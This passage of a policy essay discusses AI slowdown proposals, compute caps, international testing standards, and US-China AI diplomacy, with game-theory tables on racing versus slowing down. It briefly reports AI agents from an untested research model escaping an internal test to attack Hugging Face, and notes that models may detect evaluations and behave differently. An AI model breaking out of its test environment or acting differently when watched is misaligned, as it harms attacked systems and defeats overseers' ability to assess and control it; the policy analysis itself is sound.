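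Lawmaking is even slower. Illinois's required audits begin in 2028. If METR's trend continues until then, the best models will complete tasks more than ten times as long as the best models could in November 2026, and auditors will be following rules written before such models existed. Harris's post relies mostly on this point. Giving lawmakers time to catch up is probably the most reliable benefit of a slowdown, because Congress and the state legislatures will keep writing rules whether or not alignment research succeeds.

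Slowing down would not by itself move people or computers to safety work. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose moving the computers directly. AI companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, an independent auditor would verify the disclosures, and the share used to make models more capable would be capped. In their illustration, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for other research, such as safety, rises from 4% to 11%. Most of the remaining computing power goes to serving customers, so the company could still earn money from its existing models.

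Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at a runaway pace, by about a year. They don't expect a year to be enough to make AI safe. They want governments to use that time to agree on a longer-lasting system of control.

Anthropic has so far promised far less. In late November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again rejected stopping or pausing as infeasible and undesirable, and proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI. As a first step, for 14 days after training a new frontier model, Anthropic will not use it for research on improving future models. The law Amodei proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least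 six weeks, from November to January.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) was nearly speechless at the 14-day wait Anthropic promised. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude models might be enough to get from the start of runaway improvement to a dangerous level, and six such waits would total 12 weeks. Fourteen days also looks short compared with the time checking takes. Two researchers needed nearly a month to check Claude's attack on AES, and a whole model is much harder to assess than one piece of mathematics. The 60 to 90 days proposed for the law would at least allow time for a serious outside review.

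### Whether a slowdown would backfire

The most common objection to a slowdown is that rivals would catch up. The best openly available Chinese models are some months behind the leading American ones. If a slowdown set American companies back a year while Chinese companies kept their current pace, the Americans would lose their lead, and the most capable AI might belong to developers beyond the reach of American law.

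Supporters of a slowdown have several replies. Lifland and colleagues expect slower progress in the United States to slow China too, because Chinese developers learn from American models, either by training on their outputs, which is called distillation, or by stealing the models. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, thanks partly to export controls. American companies that had shifted their computers to other work could shift them back if a rival came close. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions.

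These replies make a short slowdown defensible, but not a long one by the United States alone. Even if Chinese developers learned more slowly from American models, they would gain ground if American developers slowed down more than they did. A delay of several months might be shorter than the American lead, but the year or two Amodei hopes for would probably need China's participation. This is why Harris's appeal on China matters so much to her call for a slowdown. The Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank, wanted American and Chinese officials to start discussing the pace of development at talks in September, though any agreement would require each side to be able to check the other's compliance.

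A slowdown would also delay benefits, including saved lives. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, each year of delay would result in about 600,000 more deaths.

The real toll is probably lower than that, because scientists could keep using existing models during a slowdown, and new drugs would still have to pass clinical trials. Supporters can also argue that a delay would save more lives on average than it would lose if it lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 10,000, since even 600,000 deaths are fewer than one ten-thousandth of the world's population. But this argument could justify almost any delay if someone claimed a large enough reduction in the risk of extinction, and nobody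 has measured how much a one-year delay would reduce it. The comparison therefore depends on whether developers would use the time to make AI safer.

Some critics suspect that the companies want protection from competitors, since the leaders have the most to gain from rules that freeze the current ranking. Investors do not seem to have minded Amodei's November announcement, as Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading. Shultz (2026) expressed doubts before Amodei's September essay, in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down*. Later events give the doubters some support. Both Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models after calling for a slowdown. On November 10, Musk predicted that xAI's next major model would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

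That behaviour is poor evidence of insincerity, because a company that wanted everyone to slow down would still have reason to race until everyone did. Whether the companies support a binding rule that hurts their own business would be better evidence. Whom the rule protects also depends on its design. A limit on the most capable models would hold back the leaders and give smaller companies a chance to catch up, whereas an expensive licence for every developer would keep the smaller ones out. American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, which is one reason Amodei says some kinds of coordination will need government support. If officials set the pace of development in public, the companies would also find it harder to write the rule for their own benefit.

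### Trump's position

Trump is the most powerful opponent of a slowdown. On September 13, the day after Amodei's essay, he told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins". He blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warnings about things that "won't happen", according to the Associated Press' *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). But he accepted that "we can put guardrails". On September 14, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax".

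Within weeks, his government was treating the risks as real enough to need attention. On September 29, he signed the accord with six AI companies, and on October 4 he put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of the new Super Intelligence Force. In November, he said he would accept guardrails only if they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. He also told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but rejected robust regulation, according to Bloomberg.

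His tone changed more than his position. He had already allowed for guardrails in September, and in November he still put winning the race first and opposed strict rules. The clearest change was that his administration went from dismissing the warnings to asking companies for audits, but audits let the government examine development without slowing it down.

The Associated Press also reported Trump's view that winning would help with the risks. That is plausible for attacks by foreign governments, because a country with better AI can build better defences, but much less plausible for loss of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, an American company, came from an American developer with some of the best AI in the world. A lead over China did not prevent that attack, and pressure to preserve the lead gives developers less time to find the faults that cause such attacks.

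Trump's term runs until January 2029. A mandatory slowdown before then would require him to change his mind, Congress to override his veto, or a state such as California to impose one on the companies under its jurisdiction.

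## What international AI safety standards would be

Harris also asked countries to adopt "global standards for testing and transparency". She did not specify what the standards would contain, who would write them or whether they would be mandatory. Governments and companies have already produced much that could count as a standard, but most of it is voluntary. By early December 2026, the European Commission had stronger legal powers over the leading American developers than any other foreign or international body. It was unclear whether those powers covered unreleased models.

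### Four things a standard could be

A global standard could be a shared principle that states an aim, such as keeping AI under human control, or a technical standard that describes in detail how to do something. The standard for shipping containers, for example, fixes their dimensions so that they fit ships and cranes everywhere. Countries can also recognize each other's rules, so that a company approved in one country can sell in another without repeating the process, or they can sign a binding treaty.

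The differences are easiest to see with a single duty, such as testing a new model for dangerous cyber abilities before release:

| Form | What the developer has to do | Who checks | Penalty for not testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared principle | Test "appropriately", as the company sees fit | Nobody officially | Bad publicity |
| Technical standard | Follow a set procedure, such as ten attempts on each of 50 unpublished simulated networks, with safeguards off | An auditor, if the company hires one | Loss of a certificate, if there is one |
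| Mutually recognized national rules | Pass the test its home country requires | The home regulator, whose result other countries accept | A fine or sales ban under national law |
| Treaty | Obey the national law that the treaty requires | National regulators, perhaps with international inspectors | National penalties for the company, and diplomatic or trade pressure on a country that does not enforce the law |

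A treaty could be binding but require only "appropriate" testing, while a technical standard could specify every detail without binding anyone. The two work best together, when a law creates the duty and a technical standard explains how to meet it. Members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, with exceptions for matters such as national security. A good testing standard could therefore spread into national laws without a new treaty.

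Mutual recognition depends on the quality of the regulator that does the checking. Aviation authorities worldwide relied heavily on the American regulator's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, most of those authorities grounded the plane before the American regulator did, and European officials insisted on their own review before it flew again. A country that accepted American cyber tests would place similar trust in American officials, who have far less experience with AI than with aircraft.

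Harris most likely meant technical standards that countries would adopt voluntarily. She wanted to "encourage" their adoption, which is a weak word for a treaty, and standards for testing would need detailed methods. She had asked for a treaty in September, so she may see common standards as a step towards one.

### Promises by companies and governments

The closest thing to a common rule for frontier developers is a set of promises that companies made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories include firms from the United States, Europe, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Each promised to assess its models for severe risks, to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Each also promised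 to publish its safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a document. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, compared with 20 that had signed the commitments. The 12 included xAI, whose framework was still a draft.

It is harder to tell whether companies follow their frameworks. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published details of the safety tests only weeks later. Google said it was keeping its promises, and the commitments had not set up a body to decide such disputes.

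Governments issued several statements in the autumn of 2026. The first was the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint appeal published on September 21 with signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The signatories wanted mandatory testing before release, evaluation by independent experts and common standards. They also asked members of the United Nations (UN) to explore creating an institution that could set standards and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. A joint statement cannot make testing mandatory, but the signatories went further than Harris did in Seoul three weeks later, because she did not propose an institution.

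French president Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The full text appears in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Signatories, including Hugging Face and OpenAI, promise to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers also promise to have ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. That promise is relevant to the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test.

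Other parts of the Paris Call are much looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them plenty of room to decline. Signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognized, but this adds little where authorities have none. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

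The published lists of signatories differ. The Dutch government listed nine governments and nine companies, while Stanciuc gave six countries and ten companies. Two weeks later, Macron counted 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign at the meeting, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Macron also argued that companies should have to accept the principles to gain market access, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). This requirement would give the Paris Call real force if large economies adopted it.

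Officials from the large economies have also discussed standards but have achieved less. Digital ministers from the G7, a group of rich democracies, met online six days after Harris spoke. Their chair's statement on frontier AI safety listed setting up a specialist high-level group as an option, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026).

The larger G20, whose members include the United States and China, took a different approach. Before its ministers met in North Carolina in September, a White House official said the United States would press them not to create new bodies to govern AI, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists "standards for AI" among the subjects of the ministers' agreement, alongside skills, intellectual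 property and supply chains. But the ministers warned against overly strict rules, according to a Thai news report, RYT9's *G20 เห็นพ้องหลักการส่งเสริมนวัตกรรม AI เตือนกฎเข้มงวดเกินไปอาจฉุดเทคโนโลยี*. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the G20 supports the kind of standards Harris wants. Britain hopes to raise international AI norms at the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

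UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the broadest appeal on November 23, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks. The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models, similar to what Harris asked for. The next day, he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

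The deadline is ambitious, because the summit's formal request was only for states to "begin discussions". Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to do nearly all the work of getting 193 countries to agree.

### Testers and laws that already exist

Government institutes that test AI models formed an international network in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union (EU), France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. A year later the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

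The institutes run joint tests partly to see whether they get the same results. In one exercise, published in July 2025, they gave AI agents tasks involving fraud, leaks of sensitive data and hacking, mainly to compare methods. This matters because small choices, such as how many attempts an agent gets or which tools it can use, may change its score considerably. The network is well placed to write a technical standard for cyber tests, but it cannot make developers take the tests.

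The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. The code requires them to examine the risk from offensive cyber abilities.

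These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with California's $1 million per violation. Although the EU wrote the Act, it applies to every company that offers a model there, wherever the company is based, so in that sense it already works as an international rule.

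South Korea, where Harris spoke, also has a binding AI law. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and uses the same threshold as California, 10²⁶ operations. Developers of models above that threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the science ministry. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A frontier developer would hardly comply to avoid so small a fine, but it might do so to protect its reputation or its relations with officials.

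### Why a common test is hard to write

A cyber test could be out of date before countries adopted it. The International Organization for Standardization, which publishes many of the world's technical standards, usually takes about three years to develop one. At the pace METR measured, the length of tasks AI models can complete would grow about a thousandfold in that time, so a test that was hard when drafting began would be trivial by the end. Publishing the test's tasks makes this worse, because the answers can end up in the training data for new models.

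The experts could standardize the testing procedure without specifying the tasks. They might require testers to use unpublished tasks, including some that no current model can solve, and to replace them every few months. The standard would then last longer, but scores from different years would be harder to compare, and somebody would have to keep paying for new tasks.

Even a good test procedure is less reliable when a model can detect that it is being tested. Two laboratories could follow the same instructions and get different results because one built a more realistic simulated network. A standard should therefore require testers to report how often the model identified the situation as a possible test, and to repeat the test in a more realistic setting if this seems to affect the model's behaviour.

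A test produces a score, but someone has to decide which score is too high. At the 2024 Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risks before the Paris summit in February 2025. They produced none in time. The Paris Call of November 2026 has no shared risk limits either, and companies still set their own.

Risk thresholds are easier to set for aviation than for AI. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and manufacturers can estimate such rates from decades of data on how parts fail. Nobody has comparable data on hacking with AI. The danger also depends on the defenders, since a model that finds security flaws becomes less dangerous once people have used it to fix them. Countries that agreed on the size of a risk might still disagree about how much to accept in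 return for a more useful model. A common threshold might have to start with extreme cases, such as a model that can break into well-defended power grids without human help.

### Models that nobody has released

A model can be dangerous before customers get it, which a duty to test before release overlooks. Most of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed break-ins during tests. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

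The exemption covers research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Its purpose is sensible, since it lets scientists experiment without satisfying a regulator about every prototype. Read literally, it also fits OpenAI's situation well, because the research model was being tested and no customer could use it.

The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's computers, but OpenAI had intended them to stay inside the test environment, so the exemption might still apply. On that reading, a company that lost control of its agents would be better off than one that sent them out deliberately, which is very unlikely to be what legislators wanted.

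The Commission has a better argument elsewhere in the Act, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess dangers from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. This suggests that they have duties before release, at least for models they eventually sell. Some of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI brought to market, so the Commission may have a stronger case over those few agents than over the main model. The Act's wording seems to support the lawyers who doubt that it covers the main model, though a court could give more weight to the Act's purpose.

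A global standard that applied only "before release" would have the same gap. A standard could avoid this by requiring tests at the end of training, or before a company's own staff and agents start using the model. California already makes large developers assess the risks of internal use. Such a rule need not burden university scientists, because very few could afford to train a model above the EU's threshold.

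### One standard or several

A frontier model is much the same product everywhere, so there is good reason to have one standard. If ten countries each required a different cyber test, a developer would have to do similar work ten times, and scarce experts would spend their time repeating it. A single standard would also help countries that cannot test models themselves. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained that small states often have no say in the rules that affect them. allAfrica reported that she also wanted her government to be able to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency.

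A single standard would spread its mistakes to every country that adopted it. Nobody yet knows which tests best predict real danger, and countries will learn this sooner if they try different ones. Developers can also train a model to do well on one familiar test without making it safer, but several secret tests are harder to prepare for. When many governments have to agree, they often settle for what the least willing government will accept.

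Several competing standards would let developers look for the one that is easiest to meet. How much this matters depends on the size of the market each standard covers. A company that wants European customers has to meet European rules, even if another country requires less. It may apply the same safeguards everywhere because that is cheaper than maintaining two versions. Competition between standards can therefore raise safety as well as lower it, but it can raise safety only if at least one large market has strict rules.

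For now, countries would do best to agree only on what they need to compare results. They could share a definition of a serious incident, a report format and a minimum procedure for cyber tests, while setting their own thresholds and adding their own tests. This would require little of them and fits Harris's phrase about testing and transparency. A single strict standard would make more sense once there is better evidence about which tests work.

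### The Geneva talks and the pace of diplomacy

Harris wrote that the window to act was "closing quickly", but governments may respond slowly, as they have in talks on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. The talks take place under a UN convention that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members agreed in Geneva on November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, to start developing rules.

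Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), drawing on The Guardian, treated the decision as a failure. That reading is more accurate than the one in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), which emphasized the target date. More than 100 states had wanted a new law, and seven of them led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Russia objected, and the final mandate is only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may create no legal obligations. The United States was also reluctant to accept binding rules, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). All 128 members must agree, so any one of them can block an instrument.

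The weapons talks began in 2013, before OpenAI existed. If talks on frontier AI started now and moved at the same speed, governments would agree to begin drafting in 2039. Even in the two years that experts now have to write the weapons text, the length of tasks that AI models can complete would grow about a hundredfold at METR's rate.

Diplomacy can move faster than this. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, governments took five months to adopt a convention that requires states to warn each other of such accidents. In 1996, governments frustrated with the convention that now covers autonomous weapons started separate talks on anti-personnel mines, and about a year later they had a treaty banning the mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the ban still did a great deal of good because many other countries had used mines. A frontier AI treaty without the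 United States and China would miss nearly all the leading developers.

Harris is therefore right that the usual pace is too slow, at least for a treaty that every country must accept. Her image of a closing window is less convincing, because it implies that late rules are useless. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima, and still helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states down to nine. Delay probably does more harm with AI, since nobody can reliably recall a model once copies are circulating, but late rules could still govern later models.

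If time is short, the modest version of Harris's request is the most useful. Leaders and companies signed the Paris Call less than four weeks after she spoke. Within Guterres's year, governments could plausibly agree to warn each other of serious AI incidents, as they did for nuclear accidents, and the testing institutes could write a first common procedure for cyber tests. A treaty with inspections would take longer and would have to include China.

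## Bringing China into an agreement

American and Chinese officials had already held a round of talks on AI when Harris asked Washington to bring China into negotiations. In late September 2026, three weeks before her speech, Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed to continue those talks and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. They did not agree to slow down or to adopt common standards, which is what Harris wants. Warnings and shared test methods require little trust, but a slowdown would require each country to know what the other was doing with its computers, and no existing system could reliably provide that information.

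### Harris's case for talking

Harris did not set out her reasoning step by step, but it has three premises:

1. Some of the dangers from AI threaten both countries.
2. Rivals can cooperate where their interests overlap.
3. Standards or a slowdown would fail without China.

If all three are true, Washington should negotiate.

The United States and China share some dangers more than others. Neither could reliably keep out a new pandemic, and an AI agent that escaped its developer's control could attack computers in either country. Cyber-attacks are different because governments carry them out too. American officials have accused Chinese state hackers of gaining lasting access to American power and water systems, which China denies. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained about the use of "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyber-attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed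 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Both governments would like to stop criminals and runaway agents without weakening their own spies.

History suggests that rivals can cooperate, but also that they may secretly break their agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and limited their missiles in 1972. But the Soviet Union also signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no inspectors to detect violations, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme.

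The United States and China already work together against the drug trade, but their cooperation on other shared problems has been fragile. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China suspended climate talks and cancelled several military talks. A dispute over another issue could also halt AI talks, even if the two countries have a strong common interest.

Safety standards could help even without China. Nearly all the leading developers are American, and binding rules for them could reduce the danger of another incident like the attack on Hugging Face whatever China did. Chinese developers are only some months behind, though, so rules that left them out would protect people less over time. The claim that nothing works without China is stronger for a slowdown, because a long one by the United States alone would give China the lead. Harris's conclusion holds in both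 cases, since talking to China requires little and might add some protection. But that is not a reason for Washington to wait for China before regulating its own companies.

### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. The only known round took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised what they called China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology industry, and the two sides issued no joint statement. The American delegation was strong in technology policy, while a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese delegation. This difference may have limited the technical discussion.

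Six months later in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the promise in their accounts of the meeting, so it is fairly firm as a statement of intent. It probably required little of them, since neither had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine, and neither can inspect the other's command system to check. But a joint statement on nuclear weapons was notable because China had broken off arms control talks with Washington that July over weapons sales to Taiwan.

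### The summits of 2026

Xi held the planned summit with Trump during a state visit to the United States from September 23 to 25, 2026. It was their second summit that year, after one in Beijing in May. Shortly before the visit, officials discussed AI during the eighth round of trade talks. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue held under the trade mechanism.

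Putting trade officials in charge has a clear advantage because they meet often. But it also makes AI safety easier to bargain away, since either side could offer to cooperate on safety in return for something unrelated. A quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt the talks.

The U.S. and Chinese governments described their AI agreement in almost the same words, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) shows. They established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The U.S. expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while China expected it "in November 2026".

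The two governments also differed over what to call the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence". The official Chinese list, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. This difference is harmless in itself, but the governments will have to define much harder terms, beginning with "incident".

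Neither description of the AI agreement mentions a slowdown or common standards. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. Berkowitz noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

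Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, described some of the Chinese side's plans for the November round in a post titled *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Someone close to the Chinese negotiators said there had been too little time in September for specifics. The post suggested that the two countries should next agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what to do if one side fails to report. This goes well beyond the September text, which contains no deadlines or penalties.

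Bessent described the American aims in a speech on November 10. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the talks have come to Harris's common standards for testing, though either country could hear the other's practices without adopting them.

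Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes and in the launch of any major military operation. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention such an agreement. In that account, Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety risks and wanted AI to remain under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's description but much less specific.

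Both governments' accounts included the Lima promise, but the evidence for the Shenzhen one comes mainly from an American official. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the Shenzhen promise would work. Its scope depends largely on what counts as "major". Some missile defences already fire automatically because a person would be too slow.

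There appears to be no public account of a separate November round of the AI dialogue. On November 24, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in the Chinese news outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the round as planned for that month. The leaders' meeting may have replaced it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What China wants

China officially favors talks but not American leadership of them. Its foreign ministry prefers the United Nations as the main forum. Xinhua reported on September 28 that the ministry described the dialogue with Washington as part of building a relationship of "strategic stability". China therefore has reasons to keep talking that have little to do with AI, such as calmer relations and recognition as an equal, and the talks could continue for those reasons without producing any safety measures.

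China's main grievance is US chip controls. On November 16, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the curbs would test the improvement in relations. A few days before the curbs, China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports. The newspaper wanted the United States to stop politicizing technology and forming opposing blocs.

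China reportedly dismissed the American slowdown proposals as a "Cold War tactic". The phrase is not in the foreign ministry's September 28 statement or in Xinhua's accounts of the Washington and Shenzhen summits, so it is unclear how far it reflects official policy. The suspicion is understandable, since Chinese leaders could see Amodei's proposal that democracies should agree first and keep their lead in computing power as a plan to stop the race while the United States is winning. Americans who want China to slow down would have to offer something in return or persuade its leaders that the danger is worse than finishing behind the United States.

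Some in China may already be worried. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026), an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models were showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

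Party officials read Qiushi, a party journal, to learn which ideas the leadership finds acceptable, so the essay is good evidence against the common American assumption that nobody powerful in China takes loss of control seriously. But the essay is not policy, and China may also find warnings about American models useful in diplomacy.

China also has legal tools it could use to carry out an agreement. Since 2023 it has required companies to register public chatbots and assess their security, largely to control their political content. On November 3, the national planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of a system, 凤凰网 reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. If the new rules cover dangerous abilities as well as banned political content, they could overlap considerably with American state laws, which would make a common standard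 much easier to write.

Two days after Harris spoke, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that under the draft, a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use one through a website or app. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk reported that month that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

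Such controls could help China stop a dangerous model from leaving the country. But the draft exempts technology that developers have already made public and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, so it would do the least to control models that anyone can download.

### Why both countries might race

A shared danger does not guarantee cooperation. To see why, suppose that the United States and China each choose to slow down or to race, and that points measure how well each country does. The numbers are invented.

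| Choices | Points without shared danger | Points with shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, −2 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | −1 each |

Without shared danger, each country scores higher by racing, whatever the other does. If China slows down, the United States gets 3 points by slowing down and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by slowing down and 1 by racing. China faces the same choice, so both countries race and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down.

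Now suppose a race is so dangerous that both countries lose 2 points whether one or both of them race. If China slows down, the United States does best by slowing down too, since it gets 3 points rather than 2. But if China races, the United States faces the danger anyway, and slowing down would leave it with −2 points rather than −1. Mutual slowing is now stable, because neither country gains by abandoning it alone. Mutual racing is stable for the same reason.

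The outcome then depends on what each country expects the other to do. Let q be the probability, as the United States estimates it, that China will slow down. On average, slowing down is worth 3q − 2(1 − q), or 5q − 2 points, to the United States, while racing is worth 2q − (1 − q), or 3q − 1. Slowing down is better only if q is greater than one half. Two governments that both fear the danger will still race if each thinks the other probably will. Talks are therefore worth holding even before they can produce a binding deal, because a government that learns how worried its rival is may change its estimate of whether that rival will slow down.

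In the example, two racers are no more dangerous than one. If each racer instead took 2 points from both countries, a race between them would leave each with −3 points, and a country would do better to slow down even if its rival raced. So the case for slowing down while a rival races depends heavily on how much danger a second racer adds, which nobody has measured.

Inspections can help even when neither country fears the danger. Under the earlier points without shared danger, a country that breaks a mutual promise to slow down gets 4 points if it escapes notice. If it is caught, which happens with probability p, both countries return to racing and it gets 1 point. On average, cheating is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p, compared with 3 for keeping the promise. Keeping the promise is worth more when p is greater than one third, so inspectors could deter cheating without catching every case.

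The threshold depends on the invented numbers, and it rises if the cheat can keep some of what it gained. If a head start left a caught cheat with 2 points instead of 1, p would have to be greater than one half. The speed of detection therefore matters as well as its certainty. At the pace METR measured, the gains from half a year of undetected cheating might already have made the violation worthwhile.

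### How each country could check the other

Chips are the best thing for inspectors to measure because frontier models need so many of them. By a rough calculation, training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would take three months on about 30,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023. With their servers and cooling, the chips would draw about 40 megawatts, as much as some 30,000 American homes.

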